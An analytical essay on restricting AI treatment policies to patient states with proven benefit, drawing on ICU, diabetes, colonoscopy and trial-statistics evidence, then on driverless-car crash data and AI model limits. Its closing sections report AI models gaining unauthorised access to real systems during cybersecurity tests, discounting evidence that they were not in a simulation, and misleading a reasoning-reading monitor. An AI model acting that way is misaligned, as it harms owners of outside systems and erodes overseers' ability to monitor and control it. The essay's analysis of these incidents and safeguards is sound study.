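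Even mostly poor recommendations might help. Physicians chose the exact treatment recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without advice, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor, so they did rely on some bad advice. But when the advice was poor, they also seemed more likely to choose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same fluid plan with a different vasopressor plan (38.8% compared with 25.5%, p = 0.09). Those neighbouring treatments were far more often the best choice than treatments further away. An earlier study of 24 clinicians had identified a similar behaviour, which HealthITAnalytics' *AI May Improve Clinician Decision-Making Within ICUs* lists as "negotiate", alongside ignoring the advice, relying on it and considering it.

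Sivaraman and colleagues think that a surprising recommendation made physicians reconsider the case. Seven participants, five of whom had seen a single recommendation, wrote that it had made them think harder. The advice may simply have shifted physicians' decisions part of the way towards a wrong answer, and the best treatment happened to lie in between. The same shift would do harm in a case where the best treatment lay in the opposite direction. Six cases are too few to separate these explanations.

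Hospitals can't assume that software has no effect on a treatment decision just because it gives only warnings and leaves most of the choice to the doctor. When the software warned against good treatments, physicians chose those treatments only 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without advice (p = 0.015).

The 47.1% also matters for restricted policies, which leave the hardest cases to clinicians. Unaided physicians chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for each case and missed the best ones more than half the time. Deferring to clinicians may avoid making care worse, but it leaves much room for improvement. These figures depend on the panel's judgement, because nobody observed how the treatments would have affected the patients.

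### Whether doctors stop unsafe advice

The AI Clinician's developers have run several experiments on how doctors respond to advice like its own. In the first, Nagendran and colleagues gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 computer-based cases each. The doctors saw either no advice, doses that other doctors had prescribed, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with the factors that had most influenced them. On average, AI advice shifted the fluid dose by 90 mL an hour without an explanation and by 85 with one, so the explanation evidently added little to its influence. The cases had no agreed right answers, so the experiment could not show whether the shifts were improvements.

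*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors would catch dangerous advice from an AI. In a simulated ward with a mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse, 38 doctors each saw six patients. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw the AI's recommendation and could then revise their choice. They also said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made two of the six unsafe by setting a dose far too high or too low.

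Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% interval 75 to 91) and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if requests for a senior colleague's opinion count as catching the error. When the nurse urged doctors to change their minds about unsafe advice, they did so only 5% of the time.

Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 recommendations are unsafe and that doctors behave as they did in the simulation. They would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe recommendations and about 284 of the 980 safe ones, so only about one in 18 of those they stopped would be unsafe. If the policy is better than the doctors, each unnecessary stop also loses some of the policy's benefit.

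Doctors on real wards could be worse at catching errors than those in the simulation. There, a third of the advice was unsafe, the errors were extreme, and the doctors had no time pressure and knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively. A doctor who has seen hundreds of sensible recommendations in a row may check the next one less carefully.

Explanations did not clearly help doctors find the errors. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the 19 doctors whose eye movements the equipment could record. The doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (an average of 962 fixations, against 704 when it was safe), but almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. The study was too small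 to distinguish this difference from chance.

### Insulin pumps that leave automatic mode

Some automated insulin pumps hand control back to the user many times. A hybrid closed-loop pump uses a glucose sensor to adjust background insulin every few minutes, while the user still enters meals. The MiniMed 670G, the first such system approved in the United States, returns to manual mode if sensor readings are unreliable, if it has delivered its maximum or minimum dose for too long, or if glucose stays very high. The user then has to take over, often at a difficult moment and sometimes without a working sensor.

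Handovers can leave patients without the policy for much of the day. In the trial that supported the pump's approval, adults used automatic mode a median of 88% of the time and adolescents 76%. *Six months of hybrid closed loop in the real-world* (Berget et al., 2020) followed 92 young people in ordinary care, whose use of automatic mode fell from 66% of the time in the first month to 51% in the sixth. A policy's value in a trial may therefore overstate what patients gain if they later spend half their time without it.

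High glucose is itself a reason for the pump to leave automatic mode, so comparing glucose in the two modes would not show how well people cope after a handover. A randomised trial, *Glycemic Outcomes of Use of CLC Versus PLGS in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown and colleagues, 2020), gives better evidence. Its 109 participants had already used a different closed-loop pump for six months in an earlier trial, where their time in the target range rose from 61% to 71%. The researchers then randomised them to keep that pump or switch to a simpler pump that only suspends insulin when it predicts low glucose. Over the next three months, time in range was 67.6% for those who kept the closed-loop pump and 60.4% for those who switched.

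People who switched lost the benefit but returned roughly to where they had started, which suggests that six months of automation had not seriously harmed their ability to manage. But the simpler pump still gave some help, which could have hidden a small loss of skill. The people who switched also knew about the change in advance, unlike someone whose pump unexpectedly leaves automatic mode overnight.

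### Colonoscopy without AI after routine use

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) found signs that endoscopists lost skill after four Polish centres introduced software to highlight possible polyps. Once the centres had the software, the date of an examination determined whether the endoscopist could use it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations in the three months before the software's introduction with those in the three months after. The share in which endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

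The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used the software, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the fall. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested workload as a possible explanation. The centres performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Tired or hurried endoscopists may miss more.

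Loss of skill alone also does not easily explain the detection rate with the software on. That rate was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% endoscopists achieved before they had any AI, although randomised trials generally find that such software increases detection. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, the heavier workload may have affected every examination, or endoscopists may have lost some skill that the software only partly made up for. The difference is small enough to be chance.

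Even if the software caused the fall, endoscopists may have kept their skill but searched less carefully when they knew the software was off. The result for patients would be the same, but a reminder might correct a lapse of attention, while lost skill would take practice to restore. Each endoscopist had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the study can't show what would happen to trainees who learn with the software from the start.

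The finding applies only partly to a restricted policy. The Polish endoscopists did the same task with and without AI, whereas doctors using a restricted policy would still make all the decisions in uncertified states and so keep practising them. They would lose practice mainly in the certified states, and would need those skills again if the software failed or the hospital withdrew a certificate. Researchers could measure this loss by randomising wards to have the software or not, then comparing how doctors from both groups treat the same simulated patients without it. The hospital would also have to compare outcomes in uncertified states between the two groups of wards, because monitoring only certified states would miss any harm to patients in the others.

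## The case for acting only on proven benefit, and the objections

A restricted policy gives up whatever the learned policy would have gained in uncertified states. The case for accepting that loss rests on four premises:

1. Standard care, meaning here what clinicians would do without the software, is an acceptable default.
2. Wrongly changing a patient's care is worse than wrongly leaving it alone.
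3. Researchers can establish benefit one patient state at a time.
4. The software can tell which state a patient is in.

### Standard care as the default

A hospital knows roughly how its patients fare under standard care, but it has only an estimate of how they would fare under a new policy. Clinicians also respond to information that no database records. If it keeps standard care, the hospital may miss an improvement, but its results are unlikely to suddenly get worse.

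However, much of standard care has never been properly tested. Intensive-care doctors have given the flu drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu) for more than two decades, and guidelines recommend it for severe influenza. Yet Burrell, Webb and Cheng, in *REMAP-CAP Oseltamivir Results Explainer*, point out that no randomised trial had tested it in intensive care. Doctors had relied on trials in people with milder illness, in whom the drug typically shortens symptoms by less than a day.

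REMAP-CAP, an international trial of treatments for severe respiratory infections, compared a five-day course of oseltamivir, a ten-day course and no antiviral in 442 critically ill patients. According to The SGEM (2026), which appraises research for emergency doctors, 20% of the five-day group, 19% of the ten-day group and 14% of the patients without an antiviral died within 90 days. The trial's statistical model gave a 98% probability that each course increases deaths.

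The raw difference in deaths, 5.8 percentage points, is less decisive because its 95% interval runs from about 2 points fewer deaths with oseltamivir to 13 points more. Adjustment raised the difference to 9.7 points. This is odd because The SGEM describes the oseltamivir patients as sicker at the start, and adjusting for that would normally shrink the difference. The trial gives good reason to doubt that oseltamivir helps these patients, but weaker reason to believe that it kills them.

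Standard care also varies. *The heterogeneous treatment effect of adjuvant therapy with corticosteroids* reports that a 2023 European guideline on pneumonia limits corticosteroids to patients with septic shock, while newer American guidelines recommend them more widely. Doctors also differ widely in when they start vasopressin. A learned policy can therefore beat the average hospital and still do worse than the best one.

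These cases weaken the claim that standard care is good, but they don't show that an untested replacement is better. If nearly every critically ill flu patient in the records got oseltamivir, an algorithm could not learn from those records what happens to such patients without it. Doubts about standard care are a reason to test it, and to compare a learned policy with each hospital's own practice.

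### Which mistake is worse?

Doctors usually want more evidence for changing a treatment than for keeping it. A wrong change harms patients and can be hard to detect. A hospital that waits can still adopt the policy later, but one that moves every patient to the new policy loses the comparison with standard care that would reveal a mistake.

Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, rejected this double standard. Patients need some treatment today, so not deciding amounts to choosing the old one. Claxton argued that a health service should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, which takes account of cost, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. Uncertainty should affect only whether to pay for more research. *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* explains that, on this view, it doesn't matter which treatment is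 current practice.

The economist Charles Manski criticises significance tests without assuming how likely each possible treatment effect is. In *Statistical inference for statistical decisions*, Manski (2019) imagines a cancer whose usual treatment gives patients one year to live, and a new treatment that gives them either four months or five years. If the new treatment is worse, a conventional trial has a 5% chance of wrongly adopting it and shortening patients' lives by eight months, an average loss of about 12 days. If it is better, the trial has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it and depriving patients of four more years, an average loss of nearly ten months. Swapping the two error rates would cut the larger average loss to about ten weeks.

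Decision theorists call this average loss regret. It is the chance of choosing the worse treatment multiplied by the harm of doing so. The minimax regret criterion picks the decision rule with the smallest maximum regret across all the effects the treatment might have. In a trial with two arms of equal size, this means choosing whichever treatment did better, however small the margin.

Suppose such a trial in one patient state finds that the learned treatment raises survival by 6 points, with a standard error of 5. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires an estimate above 8.2 points, so a hospital that follows the test keeps standard care, while one that minimises maximum regret switches to the learned treatment. The table shows how each rule would perform over many such trials, with losses in points of survival.

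| True effect of the learned treatment | Significance rule: chance of error | Average loss | Minimax regret: chance of error | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 points | 0.7% | 0.03 | 21% | 0.85 |
| +4 points | 80% | 3.20 | 21% | 0.85 |
| +7 points | 60% | 4.18 | 8% | 0.57 |
| +10 points | 36% | 3.61 | 2% | 0.23 |

The significance rule almost never adopts a harmful treatment, but it often rejects a good one. Its largest average loss is 4.2 points, about five times the 0.85 points under minimax regret. Manski reports the same pattern for a trial with 145 patients per arm, where the largest losses are 5 points under the significance rule and 1 point under minimax regret.

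A hospital could defend the significance rule by giving more weight to harm it causes than to harm it fails to prevent. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reviews Aleksey Tetenov's result that a 5% test is the right rule for someone who counts a loss from wrong adoption about 102 times as heavily as an equal loss from wrong rejection. For a 1% test, the weight is about 970. By the same calculation, the 0.05% level in the earlier Bonferroni example implies a weight of about 39,000. In the example above, keeping standard care requires a weight of at least 27, so a hospital that thought causing a death was ten times as bad as failing to prevent one would still switch.

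Few people would defend such weights, but there are better reasons for caution. Claxton's rule depends on what one believed before the trial. If learned treatments in similar states had effects averaging zero, with a standard deviation of 4 points, an estimate of 6 would imply an expected gain of 2.3 points. If those effects averaged −4, the expected gain would be −0.1, and the rule would keep standard care. Claxton's and Manski's arguments also work best with randomised data. An estimate from hospital records may be positive only because of confounding, as the vanishing gain in the stroke records suggests.

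Tetenov has also defended significance thresholds, and *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (2021) sets out the argument. Developers know more about their products than regulators do, and they decide whether to pay for a trial. Suppose a trial costs $1 million and approval is worth $20 million. If a harmful product has at most a 5% chance of passing, a developer who knows it is harmful can't expect to profit from testing it, so the threshold protects patients by deterring such trials. A developer who searches old records pays almost nothing per test, so the same reasoning would justify a much stricter threshold for those tests.

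Minimax regret also gives strange answers when the treatment groups differ in size. For an outcome such as survival, the exact rule subtracts half the number of patients in each group from the number who survived, then picks the treatment with the larger result. Suppose chance assigns only 10 of 30 patients to a new treatment, and 9 of them survive, while 15 of the 20 on the old treatment survive. The new treatment scores 4 and the old one scores 5, so the rule keeps the old treatment even though survival was 90% with the new one and 75% with the old. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) found 18 subgroups in which minimax regret withheld a treatment that a significance test supported, 2 at the 5% level and 16 more at the 10% level. Minimax regret can also choose a treatment whose estimated effect is negative.

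Some trial statisticians also treat the two mistakes unequally, but not always in favour of standard care. Viele (2026), in *REMAP-CAP Oseltamivir Results and Discussion*, would not have stopped a trial to recommend a drug on a 96% or 98% probability of benefit. He accepts stopping a trial on the same probability of harm, because he thinks it is wrong to keep exposing patients to a likely danger to become more certain. For oseltamivir, the cautious choice was to abandon standard care, but a restricted policy would have put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to stop the drug. Where standard care is risky or untested, a hospital might do better to make the less risky option the default.

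### Patients who wait longest for proof

Requiring proof in each state protects patients whose harm an average would hide, such as the Black patients in COAG who did worse with the genetic algorithm. But data on some groups accumulate slowly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in survival from 70% to 75% with a one-sided 5% test, a trial needs about 980 patients on each treatment. If every eligible patient took part, a hospital network that saw 2,000 such patients a year could enrol enough in about a year, but one that saw 100 a year would need about 20 years.

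Drug trials suggest that this delay is a real problem. In CAPE COD, a trial in severe pneumonia, hydrocortisone lowered 28-day mortality from 11.9% to 6.2%. But *Corticosteroids in immunocompromised ICU patients with pneumonia* notes that only about 6% of the patients had weakened immune systems. That is fewer than 50 people, and a drug that suppresses immunity could be particularly harmful to such patients. Similarly, Burrell and colleagues have too few data to say whether oseltamivir harms critically ill children under 12. Poor records cause the same delay as small numbers, so patients at the hospitals that the AI Clinician's developers left out would be among the last to get a certified policy.

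Losses from a significance rule are also largest where data are scarce. If the standard error in the earlier example were 10 points instead of 5, the largest average loss would double to 8.4 points, compared with 1.7 under minimax regret.

One remedy is to use evidence from other patients. Opocher describes results by Jörg Stoye showing that the minimax-regret rule for each group depends only on that group's data if effects may differ between groups without limit. If the differences are limited, pooling data across groups can be better. Later work pulls each group's estimate part of the way towards the overall average, a method called shrinkage.

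Suppose the learned treatment raises survival by an estimated 6 percentage points across all patients and 2 points in a rare group, where the standard error is 10. If true effects in different groups typically differ from the average by about 3 points, an estimate for the rare group that combines both figures is 5.7, with a standard error of 2.9, and the group passes a one-sided 5% test. If they typically differ by 6 points, the combined estimate is 4.9, with a standard error of 5.1, and the group fails. Whether the treatment is certified for the rare group therefore depends mostly on how similar the analyst assumes that group is to everyone else. In the COAG trial, assuming similarity would have been wrong for the patients the assumption was meant to help.

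Withholding an unproven policy from a rare group does not always disadvantage its patients, since the policy is also most likely to be wrong for them. The unfairness is that nobody has collected the evidence on whether it would help them. Hospitals can reduce this unfairness by enrolling more of these patients in trials, keeping better records of their care, and publishing which groups the policy has not been certified for and how long they have gone without certification.

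### When the recorded state is wrong

A certificate is useful only if the software assigns patients to the right state. To help avoid errors, the software can decline to make a recommendation when a measurement is missing, and designers can build states from facts that staff record reliably. For example, REMAP-CAP's entry criteria for the oseltamivir comparison included a positive flu test and specified kinds of breathing or blood-pressure support.

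Other important facts are harder to establish. ContagionLive's *REMAP-CAP and the Tamiflu “Pre-Release* (2026) reports that harm from oseltamivir seemed more likely in patients who joined the trial at least five days after symptoms began, and was much less clear in the others. This subgroup result is uncertain, but if this timing does matter, software would have to rely on what a very ill patient or a relative remembers.

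Software will put some patients in the wrong state. A trial that used the same records would have included these errors, and its estimate would already reflect them, so it makes sense to certify the state as the software records it, mistakes included. But as with any state that mixes different patients, the certificate can fail if the mix changes, for instance if mistakes become more common after a laboratory changes its equipment.

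The patients can also change. Opocher describes another of Stoye's results, which allows the effect in today's patients to differ from the effect in the trial by up to some limit. With the earlier estimate of 6 points and standard error of 5, minimax regret still follows the trial if the effect may have shifted by up to about 6.3 points in either direction. If it may have shifted by up to 10, minimax regret gives the treatment to a random 83% of patients. A restricted policy would withdraw the certificate. Opocher doubts that policymakers would assign treatment at random across a whole population, but hospitals already do so for the patients in their trials.

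### Randomising instead of withholding

A hospital that withholds the policy in uncertified states collects more records of standard care but learns little about the policy. It could instead randomise patients in those states between the policy and standard care. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) analyses a rule of this kind, in which a decision-maker adopts a policy if the first estimate is high enough, drops it if the estimate is low enough, and collects more data in between. The rule can give extra weight to harmful changes, so a hospital can use it and still be cautious.

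Randomising is ethical only under equipoise, which means uncertainty about which treatment is better. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that the test for equipoise should be whether experts disagree, because an individual doctor often has a preference. Many uncertified states would qualify, but not a state in which the policy recommends almost no treatment for the sickest patients. The hospital should leave the treatment of those patients to clinicians.

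Doctors' confidence can be a poor guide to the evidence. Only 79 of the 139 sites in the oseltamivir comparison offered the option of no antiviral, because some considered it unacceptable to withhold the drug. Sandercock (2026), who chairs the data monitoring committee of RECOVERY, another large trial, notes that a 2026 review had found randomised evidence on mortality from only 74 patients. REMAP-CAP had the same difficulty with hydrocortisone for pneumonia. *Glucocorticoid Treatment in Community-Acquired Pneumonia* reports that 70 of 101 centres offered both arms, which left 122 patients without the drug and 536 with it.

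When some sites refuse one arm, the arms draw patients from different sets of hospitals. Viele, using the figures first released, reports that an analysis of only the sites that offered no antiviral gave similar estimates of harm, with a probability of 96%. The SGEM, using the later preprint, describes the effect in that analysis as much smaller and very uncertain.

Equipoise can also end for patients in one state and continue for those in another. RECOVERY was still randomising hospital patients with flu to oseltamivir when the REMAP-CAP results came out. In *RECOVERY trial DMC report*, Sandercock (2026) told the trial's leaders in June that its monitoring committee had reviewed those results alongside RECOVERY's own data and saw "no cogent reason" to change the trial.

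Consent is a further obstacle, because patients in shock often can't give it and the rules on who may decide for them differ between countries. *Implementation of the Randomized Embedded Multifactorial Adaptive Platform for COVID-19 (REMAP-COVID) trial* (Huang, McVerry and colleagues, 2021) describes how a US health system arranged remote consent. Doctors usually need consent to research before assigning one of two accepted treatments at random, though they can choose either on a hunch without it.

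REMAP-CAP is a platform trial, a permanent trial in which researchers can add and drop treatments. It groups treatments into domains, such as antivirals or steroids, and can randomise the same patient in several domains. *Arguing for Adaptive Clinical Trials in Sepsis* describes how such a trial can run through the electronic medical record, so that a doctor ordering treatment can choose to have the patient randomised instead. Software with a restricted policy could offer the same choice whenever a patient enters an uncertified state. REMAP-CAP's statistical model also accounts for characteristics such as age and type of infection, which resembles the shrinkage proposed for small groups.

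The trial can also change patients' odds of getting each treatment as results come in, which statisticians call response-adaptive randomisation. Suppose survival is 70% on one treatment and 80% on the other. Of 200 patients, an average of 50 will die if they are split equally, and 45 if three quarters get the better treatment. But the unequal split makes the comparison less precise, and the trial would need about 40% more patients to make up for it. Early results can also favour the worse treatment by chance. *Should RECOVERY have used response adaptive randomisation?* notes that RECOVERY kept its odds fixed, and that not everyone accepts that adaptive designs are more ethical.

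Critics can fairly say that such trials are slow and expensive. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Hurdles for the Delivery of Clinical Trials* (2025) reports that REMAP-CAP took 5 days to get a signed contract and approved protocol in the UK and 183 days elsewhere. British sites accepted or rejected the contract without negotiating details, so much of the delay is avoidable. Sharing one platform also spreads the cost. Between January 2019 and June 2023, just over 8,000 patients provided 15,656 randomisations, nearly two each. But such organisation is hard to sustain without an emergency like the Covid pandemic.

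Even a network this large can't test every state. The 442 patients in the oseltamivir comparison came from 139 sites, about three per site, and were barely enough to judge one drug in one broad group. A hospital network would have to choose a few uncertified states with many patients where the policy often differs from clinicians' choices, randomise there, and keep standard care in the rest.

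## What carries over to other high-stakes uses of AI

Proving that a policy helps in a single patient state is hard even in medicine, where five conditions make it possible. Hospitals record what clinicians do and how their patients fare, which provides a baseline. Many patients are similar enough to compare. Doctors agree on outcomes, such as survival at 90 days, and can observe them soon enough to act. Researchers can randomise patients. When the policy makes no recommendation, a competent clinician takes over.

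Driverless taxis meet most of these conditions. General-purpose AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser to carry out long tasks, meet fewer.

| Condition | Driverless taxis | General-purpose AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded baseline | Police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties | Seldom any record of how well people do the same task |
| Many similar cases | Millions of miles on the same streets | Many requests, but long tasks differ |
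| Agreed outcome, seen soon | Injury crashes, though deaths are still too few to compare | Immediate for some software tests, late or never for harm to others |
| Option to randomise | Possible trip by trip | Easy for ordinary requests |
| Competent fallback | A safe stop, but no human driver | A weaker model or a halt, if the task allows one |

### Where a driverless car may drive

European law already limits driverless cars to stated conditions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), since amended, calls these the operational design domain. They can include the area, the type of road, the time of day and the weather. The manufacturer sets the boundaries, and the car must recognise them and anticipate crossing one. At the boundary it must stop in the safest place possible, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At that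 rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h stops in about 24 metres.

An operational design domain resembles a set of certified states, except that the manufacturer doesn't have to prove that the car beats human drivers in each condition. The regulation forbids "unreasonable risk", which it defines as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations within the domain. A car that was much safer than human drivers on dry streets and slightly less safe in rain could comply with this rule.

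The fallback also differs. A hospital returns uncertified patients to ordinary care, but a driverless taxi has no driver to take over, and a car that stops in a traffic lane is a hazard. An operator can avoid most such stops by accepting only trips entirely inside the domain. This also guards against the two-state problem, in which a policy starts a course of action that the fallback finishes badly. Sudden changes in conditions remain a problem. A headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that the robotaxi company Waymo suspended its Atlanta service when its cars could not handle floods.

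In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for driverless systems. The draft regulation will count as adopted six months after July 30 unless more than a fifth of the parties object (United Nations, 2026). *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a system must match or exceed a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must keep monitoring it after deployment. A competent driver is a stricter standard than the one in most crash studies, which compare driverless cars with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones.

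### Crash rates on the same streets

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, published an independent comparison titled *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Researchers examined 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept the 22% that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only Waymo had published its mileage. Its cars were in 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places and years. Human drivers would have had about 200 over that distance. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from 59% to 75%, and errors in judging which crashes people would have reported add to that uncertainty.

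Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers on its Safety Impact page, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo bases the human crash rates on police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the same counties. It then weights the rates in each part of a city by how much its cars drive there. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues made a similar comparison over 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

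Weighting the human crash rate by where the fleet drives can greatly change the comparison. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown, for an average of 1.6. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with a human rate of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1. If the fleet's own rate is 1.6, it equals the unweighted human average but is 48% lower than the weighted one.

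Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to it would be 74% instead of 82%. The overall advantage is large enough that such choices don't eliminate it, but the results for individual cities are less stable.

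| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more (small sample) | 84% fewer |

San Francisco has the largest reduction of the four cities in one column and one of the smallest in the other. The two analyses count different crashes, cover different years and build the baseline differently, and any of these could explain the gap. Someone who wanted to certify the cars city by city would first have to find out why the results differ.

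Waymo's results also vary by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at human rates, but 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169 expected. In most rear-end crashes, the other vehicle hits the driverless car. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied federal reports from all operators and found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles struck driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars struck them. Engineers can use crash types to decide where to look for problems, but crash types can't serve as certified states, because nobody knows before a trip what kind of crash it might end in. Certifying by hour or weather would require human mileage data for the same conditions. Waymo can't adjust for time of day because its mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

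Driverless cars are often empty, which complicates comparisons of injury rates. Jang found that 52% of driverless cars in reported crashes had nobody inside, and estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%. This is good evidence that empty seats explain only a small part of the driverless cars' advantage.

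This evidence does not cover every road. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo did not drive on freeways during the IIHS study, and that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Waymo's own comparison also excludes freeways, and the cities it covers get little snow.

A ride-hailing company could go further and randomly assign a driverless car or a human driver to each requested trip that either could make, which would balance time of day, weather and route. At the injury rates Waymo reports, about 3 million miles in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference in injury rates. The trial would also compare the cars with the drivers they would replace. Waymo says no public data are good enough to compare its cars with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

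### A limit set request by request

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is restricted request by request. Separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers those instead. In its launch announcement, Anthropic says this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that it set the classifiers cautiously enough to catch some harmless requests.

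Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current rules. The checks now cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, and the topic determines which model takes over. Some requests get no answer from any model. In Anthropic's apps, users see a notice when the model changes, and the conversation stays with the weaker model unless they switch back.

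This arrangement resembles a restricted treatment policy, with the older model as the fallback, but it reverses the burden of proof. Fable answers everything except in areas where Anthropic thinks misuse could do serious damage, which is closer to the contraindications on a drug label. The limit exists to protect other people, and it may give a user with a harmless biology question a worse answer.

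Anthropic could measure that loss more easily than a hospital could. It could randomly assign half of ordinary programming requests to each model and compare how often the code passed its tests. The harm the limit is meant to prevent is much harder to measure, because it is rare, may come months later and may never be traced to a conversation. The limit therefore rests mainly on expert judgement, as do the limits in Utah's prescribing pilots.

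Users also need to know when a limit applies. Fortune (2026) reports that, after strong criticism from researchers and developers, Anthropic withdrew a policy that had secretly restricted Fable 5's use for AI research. A hidden fallback misleads anyone comparing a stronger model with a weaker one, because some answers they attribute to the stronger model come from a restricted version. The current rules still restrict a narrow set of AI development tasks, but users can see when the fallback happens.

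### When a model misjudges its situation

A limit that depends on the situation works only if something recognises the situation correctly. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

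The models tended to discount evidence that their surroundings were real. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 (the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some safeguards removed) repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, they were much more likely to judge the surroundings real. Those copies had not seen the model's instructions, so part of the difference may reflect reasonable trust in what it had been told. But when Anthropic replayed the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still went ahead, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

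Anthropic suggests that training may contribute, because many training tasks are simulated. Suppose 99% of a model's past tasks were simulated, and it sees evidence that is 20 times as likely in a real system as in a simulation. The odds of a simulation fall from 99 to 1 to about 5 to 1, so the model would still conclude that it is probably in a simulation. If half of its past tasks had been real, the same evidence would make a real system 20 times as likely as a simulated one. Training mostly on simulated tasks could therefore explain an honest mistake, but it doesn't explain why a model would take harmful actions when it might be wrong.

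Hospital software also misclassifies patients' conditions, but an error in a laboratory result doesn't depend on which treatment the software recommends. In these incidents, the mistakes favoured continuing with the task. They also misled one of the safeguards, a monitoring system that flagged about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident when it read the model's reasoning along with its actions, and about 50% when it read the actions alone. Whatever classifies an agent's situation should therefore not rely on the agent's own account of it.

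Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of this. The launch announcement described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. When Anthropic later simulated the conditions of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and Opus 4.8 did so in 39%. The simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. But two models with similar overall ratings behaved very differently in one kind of situation, much as a good average survival rate can hide a group of patients whom a policy harms.

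### Lessons that transfer

Developers in any field should compare a system with what people would otherwise use. An agent that introduces a serious fault in one of every 1,000 software changes may be an improvement or a danger, depending on how often programmers do the same. Developers should also name the baseline they used. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Those figures are close, but in sepsis the choice of baseline could decide whether a policy looked better or worse.

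Tests should cover the whole system as people will use it. Waymo's crash figures cover it fairly well, because they include crashes into its stopped cars and any effect of the remote staff who advise the cars in unusual situations. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests ran without the safeguards in its released products, so they don't show how those products would behave. Testers also can't just assume that the safeguards would have worked. One safeguard, designed to block dangerous actions in Anthropic's programming tool, would have stopped 66% of the model's actions in one incident but only 7% in another.

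Gains estimated from records deserve the same suspicion outside medicine. In the crash reports Jang studied, only the driverless car was towed in 791 crashes and only the other vehicle in 159, probably because operators collect any car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. If any towing counts as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes make up about ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers, but no reversing crashes remain if only the other vehicle's towing counts. Records of AI agents can be biased in a different way, because people may give their hardest tasks to the strongest model, which can make it look worse than it is. Randomly assigning tasks would remove this bias.

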